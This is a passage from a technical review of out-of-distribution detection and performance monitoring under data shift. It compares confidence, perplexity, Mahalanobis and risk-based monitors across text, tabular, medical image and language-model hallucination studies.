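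Because the inputs are unchanged, any detector that uses only the inputs has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Monitoring the model's confidence doesn't help, because the same inputs produce the same outputs. In the bound, the divergence is zero and the best joint error is 15%, so here the bound equals the actual error, but neither can be calculated from the inputs alone.

### Fourteen pairs of text datasets

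*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) measured both detection and accuracy, using models that are tiny by today's standards. It compared a classifier's confidence (MSP) with a language model's perplexity. It divided features into semantic and background, and predicted on that basis that confidence would respond mainly to semantic features and perplexity to both.

A simulation tested this prediction. Each example had 200 numerical features and belonged to one of two equally common classes. The classes had opposite averages on the semantic features and the same average on the background features. The researchers designed the data, so they could calculate p(y|x) and p(x) exactly, and poor training couldn't affect the comparison.

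The simulation of semantic shift used 40 semantic and 160 background features and varied how many semantic features the ID and OOD data shared, averaging over 20 random draws. Confidence generally did better than density, the simulation's counterpart of perplexity. Both were near chance when all the semantic features overlapped and near perfect when none did. The simulation of background shift, which corresponds to the mobile-app example, moved both classes the same distance along the background features. Density could detect this shift, but confidence did not improve however the features were divided, because the best possible classifier gives background features a weight of zero.

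For real text, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa (110 million parameters) as the classifier and GPT-2 (117 million) as the language model. Two of the 14 dataset pairs involved new classes. In one, the ID data was the five most common categories of HuffPost news articles, and the OOD data was the other 36. Confidence had an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. In the other, the ID data was four of 14 classes of Wikipedia articles, and confidence had an AUROC of 88.8% and perplexity 75.4%. In both pairs, the classifier got every OOD example wrong because it had no correct label to choose, and its confidence detected those examples better than the language model's perplexity did.

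In the other 12 pairs, both datasets were for the same task. Three datasets were for sentiment classification. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews of different lengths, while Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The other three datasets (SNLI, MNLI and RTE) were for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another.

| Trained on → tested on | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Change in accuracy (points) |
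|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| SNLI → RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE → SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE → MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
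| MNLI → RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

Perplexity was the better detector in 11 of the 12 pairs, but it was a poor guide to how much accuracy the classifier lost. It separated Yelp from SST-2 almost perfectly, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp. It separated RTE from SNLI a little less well, yet accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The rank correlation between AUROC and the loss of accuracy is only about 0.2 for perplexity, compared with about 0.8 for confidence. These figures are rough because the 12 pairs are built from six datasets and are not independent, but the gap between them is large.

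By the usual scoring, confidence failed on SST-2 and Yelp, since an AUROC of 57.5% is close to chance. But a warning of unreliable answers would have been wrong, because the classifier still generalised well. The paper explains that confidence is near chance in such cases because a well-calibrated model is also confident when it is right about OOD data. It suggests that developers facing this kind of shift may do better to adapt the model than to detect the shift.

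The SNLI and RTE results also show that the harm depends on which dataset the classifier is trained on. A classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE, while one trained on RTE gained 6.9 points on SNLI. The divergence in the bound is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. This is probably partly because RTE is harder, as a classifier trained on RTE got only 75.1% right on RTE itself. The drop also can't be attributed to subject matter alone, because the researchers had to merge SNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels to match RTE's two-label scheme.

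They then varied the size of the shift in real text. When they appended up to 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews, from Wikipedia for the ID data and from online comments for the OOD data, perplexity responded more than confidence. Confidence responded more when they moved news categories from the ID set to the OOD set ten at a time. With a larger RoBERTa, confidence did as well as perplexity on the IMDB and Yelp pair. The researchers speculate that the larger model had learned some background features, so a bigger classifier's confidence may respond more to harmless changes.

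Neither perplexity nor confidence was dependable on datasets designed to exploit known weaknesses of language models. One of these, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Perplexity detected it with an AUROC of 98.3%, while confidence reached only 55.0%, which is consistent with a classifier that has learned to treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other. On another set, made by adding "and true is true" five times to one of the texts, perplexity's AUROC was 19.6%, far below chance, because the repetition made the altered texts more predictable than normal ones.

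### Harmful and benign shift in tables

Recent work defines a shift as harmful if it lowers performance by more than a set tolerance and benign if it doesn't. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which read a table of labelled examples as a prompt and predict the labels of new rows without retraining. The study used seven datasets of ordinary tables and seven of images or texts that other models had converted into numerical features.

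Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold for harm at

Δ* = √( ln(1/δ) / N )

where N is the number of inputs used to measure accuracy and δ is the accepted chance of mistaking sampling noise for a real drop. With N = 1,280 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 4.8 percentage points. It is a limit on what the test can reliably measure, not a judgement about how much loss a user can tolerate. With 1,600 inputs it would be 4.3 points, and two of the seven benign datasets would count as harmful. A hospital would presumably want to choose its tolerance on medical grounds.

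The detectors tested batches of 128 inputs, with thresholds set to flag 5% of reference batches. In the table below, the first seven shifts are benign and the rest are harmful.

| Dataset and change | Change in accuracy (points) | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: men to women | +9.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes: emergency to elective patients | +2.3 | 100% | 36% |
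| Amazon: new reviewers | −1.5 | 29% | 22% |
| Credit Default: university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 45% |
| Folktables: another US state | −3.1 | 88% | 47% |
| Bank Marketing: before and after the 2008 crash | −4.4 | 95% | 100% |
| CelebA: hair colour and gender paired differently | −4.5 | 100% | 37% |
| CivilComments: comments that mention identities | −7.4 | 32% | 100% |
| Camelyon17: another hospital | −8.9 | 43% | 97% |
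| Waterbirds: birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 18% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10: newly collected photos | −12.4 | 55% | 96% |
| UCI Heart: another hospital | −15.5 | 100% | 74% |
| PACS: photos to art and sketches | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype: low to high forest | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over datasets, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 87% of batches under benign shift but only 64% under harmful shift. MSP did better, flagging 55% of benign batches and 95% of harmful ones. On Covertype, accuracy fell from 90% to 7%. This is probably close to the missing-label case, because the forest above 3,000 metres consists of subalpine species that are presumably scarce lower down.

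Adult Income is the clearest benign case. The model predicts from 1994 US census records whether a person has a high income. When the reference examples were all men and the new inputs all women, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, because fewer women had high incomes and the answer "low" was right more often. The inputs differed greatly, and 12 of the 15 standard detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested flagged every batch.

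They also derive an exact formula for the loss of accuracy. Let r(x,y) be the ratio p₁(x,y)/p₀(x,y), which shows how much more common an example is in the new data than in the reference data. Let ℓ(x,y) be 1 if the model gets the example wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error on the new data is the reference average of r·ℓ, and the error on the reference data is the average of ℓ. The loss of accuracy is therefore

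Δ = E₀[ (r − 1) · ℓ ]

where E₀ is an average over the reference data. Examples that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much more or less common they become.

For example, a model might get 10% of its reference inputs wrong. If those inputs become twice as common, its error doubles to 20%, although only a tenth of the probability has moved. If probability instead moves within the other 90%, so that some kinds of input nearly vanish and others multiply, the error stays at 10%, even though the shift can be far larger. The formula requires every new example to be possible under the reference distribution, so it doesn't cover new classes, which the model always gets wrong because it has no label for them.

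Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector called CALD that is meant to respond to shifts that make the model do worse. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a small set of labelled reference rows while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. If the batch resembles the reference data, these two goals conflict and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If the batch differs, the conflict is weaker and the loss falls, and CALD raises an alarm when it is unusually low.

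CALD improves modestly on MSP, the simplest baseline. With TabICL, one of the two PFNs tested, both methods flagged on average 95% of batches under harmful shift, but CALD flagged 43% under benign shift, compared with 55% for MSP. With TabPFN, the other PFN, CALD flagged 77% under harmful shift and 53% under benign shift. The researchers used known OOD data to help choose the retraining speed for these results, although they report similar average performance with a fixed speed.

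CALD correctly flagged none of the Adult Income batches, even though its score separated the men from the women perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. It flagged none because the loss happened to rise, and the test checks only for a fall.

Distance can still track harm when a single kind of shift varies only in severity. As Nguyen and colleagues raised the share of birds on unusual backgrounds in Waterbirds, accuracy fell and CALD's AUROC climbed steadily from 0.5 to 1. Distance is less reliable for comparing different kinds of shift. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no detector based on the model's features alone can match harm perfectly, because such a detector also responds to changes among inputs that the model gets right.

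### One pathology model at two new sites

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a similar contrast within one medical task. They tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares a tissue image with short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. Their reference images came from three sites with the same scanner. They then drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other sites, which used different scanners.

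Both sites differed strongly from the reference data. Two measures of distance were about 25 times their normal variation within that data, and the Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times its normal value at one site and 270 times at the other. The model's AUROC for telling tumours from normal tissue fell by about 0.25 at the site with the smaller Mahalanobis shift, but rose by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 at the site with the larger one.

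The model's confidence did move in the right direction. Guan and Zhou measured how far its tumour probabilities were from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the site where performance dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They take this as evidence that output-based monitoring is more informative about harm. The finding is encouraging and agrees with the 2021 text results, but the 40 batches come from only two new sites. The batches show that the result at each site is stable, but they don't show whether confidence would track performance at a third.

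### Is a shift alarm still a useful early warning?

Guan and Zhou nevertheless defend shift detection as an early warning. It needs no labels and can show that something has changed before anyone knows whether the change matters. An engineer who learns that a hospital has replaced its scanner can check the model before errors accumulate. On this view, some false alarms about benign shifts are acceptable in exchange for earlier warning.

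The study by Nguyen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well an alarm predicts harm. Suppose a shift has occurred, and harmful and benign shifts are equally likely. At the average rates for the study's 14 datasets, an alarm from MSP raises the probability of harm from 50% to 63%, while an alarm from the Mahalanobis distance *lowers* it to 42%. The datasets aren't a random sample of real shifts, so the exact numbers won't apply elsewhere. But if a team responds to alarms by retraining or withdrawing the model, many of those decisions will be unnecessary.

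The early-warning argument is much stronger if an alarm only leads someone to label a few hundred new inputs. The labels then show whether performance has fallen, and the detector only helps decide when to collect them. The detector can still miss a drop in performance, because a changed labeling guideline can make the model do worse without changing its inputs.

### Monitoring the risk itself

The alternative is to test directly for a loss of performance. Guan and colleagues distinguish data monitoring, which tests whether p(x) has changed, from model monitoring, which tests whether the model's behaviour has changed. When labels are available, model monitoring can check whether accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen margin. The margin excludes drops too small to matter, whereas data monitoring, given enough data, can detect even a negligible change in p(x).

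Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, formulate such a check as a hypothesis test. The risk R is the model's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. R₀ is the risk under normal conditions, and the running risk R̄ₜ is the average risk over all time steps from deployment up to t. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, and the hypotheses are

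H₀: R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε at every time t

H₁: R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε at some time t

These risks can only be estimated, so the monitor computes an upper confidence bound on the normal risk and a lower confidence bound on the running risk. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance, ε. For example, suppose a model makes errors on 8% of 1,000 labelled inputs before deployment. A standard formula gives an upper bound of about 11.9% at 95% confidence. If ε is 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds 16.9%.

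The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, because with an ordinary confidence interval, a monitor that checked every day would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Zhang and colleagues use a construction that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, without any assumption about how the data shift. In their experiments, though, they generally set this limit at 25%, which is probably too high for many safety uses.

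Calculating errors requires correct labels, which are often slow or expensive to get. Label-free monitors instead estimate errors from other signals, such as the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues object that these monitors' guarantees depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to validate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a fall in average confidence approximates the loss of accuracy under certain conditions. One condition is that confidence matches accuracy on the shifted data, and checking this requires labels from that data.

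Zhang and colleagues compromise by using a few real labels and many guessed ones. A second model guesses labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the real labels correct its bias. Suppose the guesses put the deployed model's error at 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 10% on the labelled ones, where the true error is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. It is right on average even if the second model is poor. Better guesses make it less noisy, so the monitor can raise a justified alarm sooner.

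In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 onwards the researchers added questions that it couldn't answer correctly. The combined monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step. The running risk passed the allowed limit at about step 280. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the real labels did so at about step 530. The average alarm time varied with the choice of second model, from step 509 for the weakest to step 450 for GPT-4.1, so today's stronger models might shorten the delay further. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only version at about step 800, while a label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test.

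Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. If a model's error is 5% for 200 steps and then jumps to 25%, the running average passes 10% after another 67 steps. After 2,000 steps at 5%, it would take 667. Zhang and colleagues chose the running risk because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, and they point to other methods for detecting violations at a particular moment.

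A shift alarm can be faster than this, so the two kinds of monitoring work well together. A team could label a small random sample of inputs all the time and a larger one whenever the inputs change. Without the constant sample, nobody would notice the new blood-pressure guideline, because the inputs would still look normal.

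## Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs also find wrong answers?

Monitoring the average risk can show that 10% of a model's diagnoses are wrong, but not which ones. Catching individual mistakes requires a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones, whereas most OOD benchmarks measure how well a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe four cases using a classifier that sorts photos into "ape" and "bear". The classifier correctly labels most photos that resemble its training photos (familiar and right), but it may mislabel a bear half hidden by a tree (familiar and wrong). It may correctly label a kind of ape missing from the training photos (unfamiliar and right). A meerkat always gets a wrong label (unfamiliar and wrong).

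A detector of unfamiliar inputs and a failure detector should both flag the meerkat, but only the first should flag the new ape and only the second should flag the hidden bear. The two goals therefore conflict on unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right and familiar inputs that it gets wrong. If all the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, the model gets them all wrong, so the goals conflict only on familiar inputs.

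The invented anomaly scores below show how much the choice of goal can matter.

| Photo | Familiar? | Answer | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in plain view | Yes | Right | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Brown bear in plain view | Yes | Right | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Brown bear half hidden | Yes | Wrong | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| New kind of ape | No | Right | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Drawing of a bear | No | Right | 6 | 2 | 5 |
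| Meerkat | No | Wrong | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **AUROC for unfamiliar photos** | | | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| **AUROC for wrong answers** | | | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Detector A ranks first at finding unfamiliar photos and last at finding wrong answers, while B does the reverse. A would rank first on a standard OOD benchmark, yet it gives the hidden bear the lowest score of all. Jaeger and colleagues object that such benchmarks reward a detector for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong.

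### The risk-coverage curve

AUROC for wrong answers measures only how well a score separates them from correct ones, so it ignores how many mistakes the classifier makes. The risk-coverage curve reflects both. Coverage is the share of predictions that a system accepts, and risk is the share of those accepted predictions that are wrong. To draw the curve, one accepts predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and recalculates the risk after each. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so a lower value is better.

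| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 20% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.70 | Right | 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

The average of the five risks is 19.7%. A perfect ranking, which puts both wrong answers last, would give 13%. The average can't reach zero because a system that accepts every answer also accepts both mistakes.

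If a better classifier gets the last prediction right at the same confidence, the AURC improves to 15.7%. But the AUROC for wrong answers falls from 0.83 to 0.50, because the remaining mistake is harder to pick out by its confidence. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) avoid risk-coverage curves in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* because a score can look better merely by coming with a more accurate classifier.

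Jaeger and colleagues see the same property as an advantage. Their example compares ConfidNet, an added network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier gives to the true class, with a version of MSP that averages 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the classifier switched off. ConfidNet had a better AUROC for wrong answers. But training the classifier for averaging also made it more accurate, and the MSP version had a better AURC on CIFAR-100 (6.7%, against 7.3% for ConfidNet). AURC is the better measure for choosing a whole system, while AUROC is more useful to a developer who can't change the classifier.

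### MSP against its rivals in 2022 and 2023

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from different research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. They used six image datasets and classified the images with convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The test images included ordinary ones, new kinds of object within familiar classes, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes, both near and far OOD. The methods included MSP, the largest logit, several scores based on randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout), three methods that train a network to estimate its own confidence, and the Mahalanobis distance.

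None of the methods beat MSP across this range of failures. The AURC results below are for the vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the reference data.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
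| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The exception was new classes, where methods from OOD research often did best, especially when the new classes were very different from the old ones, although the Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on house numbers. For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the scores didn't penalize methods for accepting them. A deployed system would have to deal with these errors as well as new classes.

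They also found that rounding can lower MSP's measured performance. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a very confident classifier's top probabilities often round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the vision transformer's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 86% to 95%. Some published improvements over MSP may therefore be partly due to rounding.

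Bernhardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in medicine. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and retinal photographs. No advanced score consistently beat MSP at finding mistakes on familiar kinds of images, although several had done well at OOD detection or calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help find mistakes, because it can change the confidence values without changing their order.

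Averly and Chao proposed in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that a detector should reject exactly the inputs that the deployed classifier gets wrong. Whether it should reject a sketch of a dog then depends on the classifier. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36% of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, while CLIP, a model trained on more diverse images, correctly labelled 61%. With thresholds that kept 95% of ordinary images, MSP accepted 72% of the renditions for ResNet-50 and 92% for CLIP. A benchmark that treats every rendition as OOD would therefore score MSP lower with CLIP, even though CLIP labelled far more of them correctly. MSP still accepted many of CLIP's mistakes, since it accepted 92% of the renditions and CLIP labelled only 61% correctly.

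Averly and Chao compared five detection methods on ImageNet. MSP was best at finding mistakes on ordinary images and generally best on familiar objects in new styles, but no method was clearly best on new classes. They also suggest setting the threshold to keep 95% of *correctly classified* familiar images rather than 95% of all familiar images. Misclassified images tend to have lower confidence, so leaving them out of the calculation allows a stricter threshold. This change improved detection of new classes for all five methods, with the largest gain for MSP.

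### What newer comparisons add

Later work largely supports this division between the two goals. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four small and medium-sized image datasets. Scores based on probabilities, including MSP, were best at finding mistakes on familiar images. With a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were best at detecting OOD images close to the reference data, while scores based on the geometry of the network's features became more competitive for more distant images. A different group of scores worked best with vision transformers, so the best choice depends on the model as well as the goal.

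*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that recognise actions from video and motion data. MSP detected wrong answers better than energy on three of four datasets, by 3 to 7 points of AUROC, and almost equally well on the fourth. This is plausible because energy also penalises inputs with weak evidence for every class, which the classifier can still label correctly.

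One could also use a separate score for each goal. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if it passes both an OOD threshold and a confidence threshold. They test this on mixtures of familiar and OOD images, and count an accepted image as an error if it is OOD or misclassified. The AURC results below are for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K.

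| Score | Mixture with near OOD | Mixture with far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Energy alone | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| MSP and energy | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| MSP and Mahalanobis distance | 22.6% | 7.7% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP reduced the average risk by about a fifth for far OOD data but only 6% for near OOD data. Adding energy made almost no difference. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the metric uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a second score can never worsen the result. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on one OOD dataset and tested them on another. Using two scores still helped slightly. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 26.0% with both scores, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for the single scores.

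A second score helps to find mistakes only if it adds information that confidence doesn't already contain. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examine this for a popular kind of check that slightly rotates, blurs or otherwise alters an image and measures whether the prediction changes. Let γ be the lead of the top logit over the next. For another class to overtake it, the changes a and b in the two classes' logits must satisfy |a| + |b| ≥ γ. Since |a| + |b| is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), a changed prediction implies

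γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector of changes in all the logits. The original output already reveals γ. The check can therefore add information only if wrong answers' logits move more than those of right answers with the same lead. On unaltered test images they hardly did: the size of the movement predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515. The full consistency score did worse than MSP in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

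The check was more useful where confidence was misleading. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 at separating clean images from ones that an attacker had subtly altered to fool the classifier. MSP reached only 0.37, because the classifier tended to be more confident on the altered images. The check also helped with noisy photos, but it had no such advantage on other types of shift.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well

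Robots can succeed in unfamiliar situations. *VLA-Scope* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Its detector separates unfamiliar situations from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.945. But the robot failed in 27.5% of runs with an unfamiliar layout and 77.5% of runs with an unfamiliar camera setup, and every type of unfamiliar situation included both successes and failures. It succeeded in 751 of 1,400 unfamiliar runs overall, so stopping it in every unfamiliar situation would interrupt more successes than failures. A separate failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.69 after ten actions and 0.85 after sixty, which suggests that the robot's progress provides a lot of information about failure beyond the initial novelty.

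Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, offer a mathematical explanation of why the size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect. Let f be the model's output, p the density of the reference data and q the density of the new data. Their measure is

S = −E_q[ ∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x)) ]

where E_q is an average over the new data. The first gradient describes which changes in the input affect the output, and the second describes how the data have moved. If the two are perpendicular everywhere, S is zero, however large the shift.

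One simple experiment shifted two-dimensional data in different directions. The model was most sensitive when one input rose as the other fell, and its error was largest for shifts in that direction. The sensitivity measure, S, followed the error, while a score based only on density stayed nearly constant. However, a large S doesn't always mean a large error, because a good model should also change its output when the correct answer changes.

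### Hallucination as an out-of-distribution problem

Language models can give fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. This lets them apply OOD scores at every step and average them over the answer. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, including a mistake in arithmetic.

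One of their scores, fDBD, measures how far the model's internal features are from the point where another token would overtake its first choice. Let z be the feature vector, w and b the output layer's weights and bias for the top token, and w′ and b′ those for a rival. The distance is approximately

D = |(w − w′) · z + (b − b′)| / ‖w − w′‖

The numerator is the difference between the two logits, and the denominator converts it into a distance in feature space. The score averages D over many rival tokens and adjusts for the size of the features, and a small value indicates uncertainty.

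The table shows the AUROC for detecting incorrect answers on commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA). Perplexity is computed on the model's own answer, so it measures the model's confidence, not how unfamiliar the question is.

| Model and task | Perplexity | Best other baseline | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 63.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
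| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 72.9% | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 61.9% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.5% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 71.7% | 74.2% | 78.2% |

fDBD beat the strongest baseline by 1 to 4.5 points, and it was cheaper than the baselines that compare several answers to the same question. These are useful gains, though an AUROC below 80% still leaves many mistakes undetected. Liu and colleagues add that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions with very short answers.

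These results don't show that unfamiliar questions cause hallucinations. The scores come from OOD research on images, where they used the average of the training features. The training data of language models are too large, and often too secret, to compute that average, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a point calculated from the model's own weights. For Llama, that point is zero, so the scores don't measure distance from any reference data and work more like refined confidence scores.

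### What do hidden states add?

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested how much a model's hidden states (its internal activations) add to a strong baseline for predicting errors. The baseline combined the text of the question and answer, the answer's format, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They trained simple classifiers on these signals, then added one trained on hidden states.

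One task asked for the catalogue identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained an invented identifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.915 on this task. The baseline scored 0.971, and adding hidden states raised that only to 0.975. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808, a gain of 0.039. The gain on those questions was 0.060 over a weaker baseline that left out the model's full response, so part of the apparent benefit of hidden states came from information already in the response.

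The gain of 0.004 was over the first baseline, which had little room to improve. The two gains closed about 14% and 17% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, which are fairly similar shares. Hidden states may therefore still be useful, but the study shows that a high AUROC from them alone is weak evidence of how much they would add to a good detector.

The result from Li and colleagues is even weaker evidence about novelty scores, because they trained their hidden-state classifier on examples of right and wrong answers. Novelty scores don't use such labels, which puts them at a serious disadvantage in finding errors. However, the main classifier was linear and used a single layer, so it couldn't reproduce a nonlinear measure such as the Mahalanobis distance. More flexible classifiers did no better on the multiple-choice questions in tests with another model, Qwen2.5-7B. A novelty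 score would probably add little here, but showing that would require adding one to the same baseline. Liu and colleagues don't settle this either, because they compare fDBD with individual baselines rather than a combination of them.

### When new things are the target

For some purposes, the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs. Suppose ecologists use a classifier to sort photos from wildlife cameras and want to know when a species it has no label for appears. A blurry photo of a common deer may well get a wrong label, but it won't help them find such a species. They would rightly prefer Detector A from the invented example, which ranked the unfamiliar photos first.

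The same applies to data collection, where a team with millions of unlabelled images wants to label the kinds its dataset lacks. An unfamiliar image can be worth labelling even if the current model gets it right, because it adds variety. In continual learning, where a model learns new classes over time, someone has to notice each new class before the model can learn it. Jaeger and colleagues also accept outlier labels as a suitable target in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose mistakes could be detected instead.

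For these uses, the AUROC for new classes is a sensible measure if the test includes the kinds of new inputs the user cares about. A new species of deer looks much more like the known animals than a house number does, so the ecologists should give most weight to near-OOD results.

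## Do image benchmarks measure new content or new appearance?

A high AUROC for new classes would reassure the ecologists only if the detector identified new species by their content. In most image benchmarks, the ID and OOD images come from different datasets. These usually differ in source, framing and resolution as well as in class, so a detector can separate them without using class differences.

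CIFAR-10 shows whole animals and vehicles, while SVHN shows tightly cropped house numbers. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them and SVHN in 57%. They object to classing an image as OOD based on which dataset it came from. For example, a classifier trained on Places365, a collection of scene photos, labelled an ImageNet photo of an alp "mountain". The usual protocol counts this photo as OOD because Places365 has no class named "alp", but most users would accept the label.

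### Style alone can solve a benchmark

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector that measures little besides style. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used only its first layer. Each filter in that layer responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge, and produces a map of how strongly the pattern appears at each position. For a map z of height H and width W, they computed the mean and the standard deviation:

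μ = (1/HW) Σ z(h,w)

σ = √( (1/HW) Σ (z(h,w) − μ)² )

These numbers record how strong and how uneven a pattern is across the image, but not where it appears, so they contain little information about shape. Yang, Zhou and Liu fitted a probability model to the numbers for the training digits and flagged images that were improbable under it. This detector had an AUROC of 99.8% on images of letters and at least 99.9% on clothes, textures and small photos of objects. On average, it beat MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. The test was easy because most of these images look nothing like handwritten digits, but the near-perfect scores required hardly any information about shape.

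*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* trained a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activation at four depths. In the early layers, which respond mainly to edges and texture, the other six CIFAR-10 classes produced almost the same activations as the four training classes, and they differed only in later layers. Images of house numbers already differed in the early layers.

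### Early repairs

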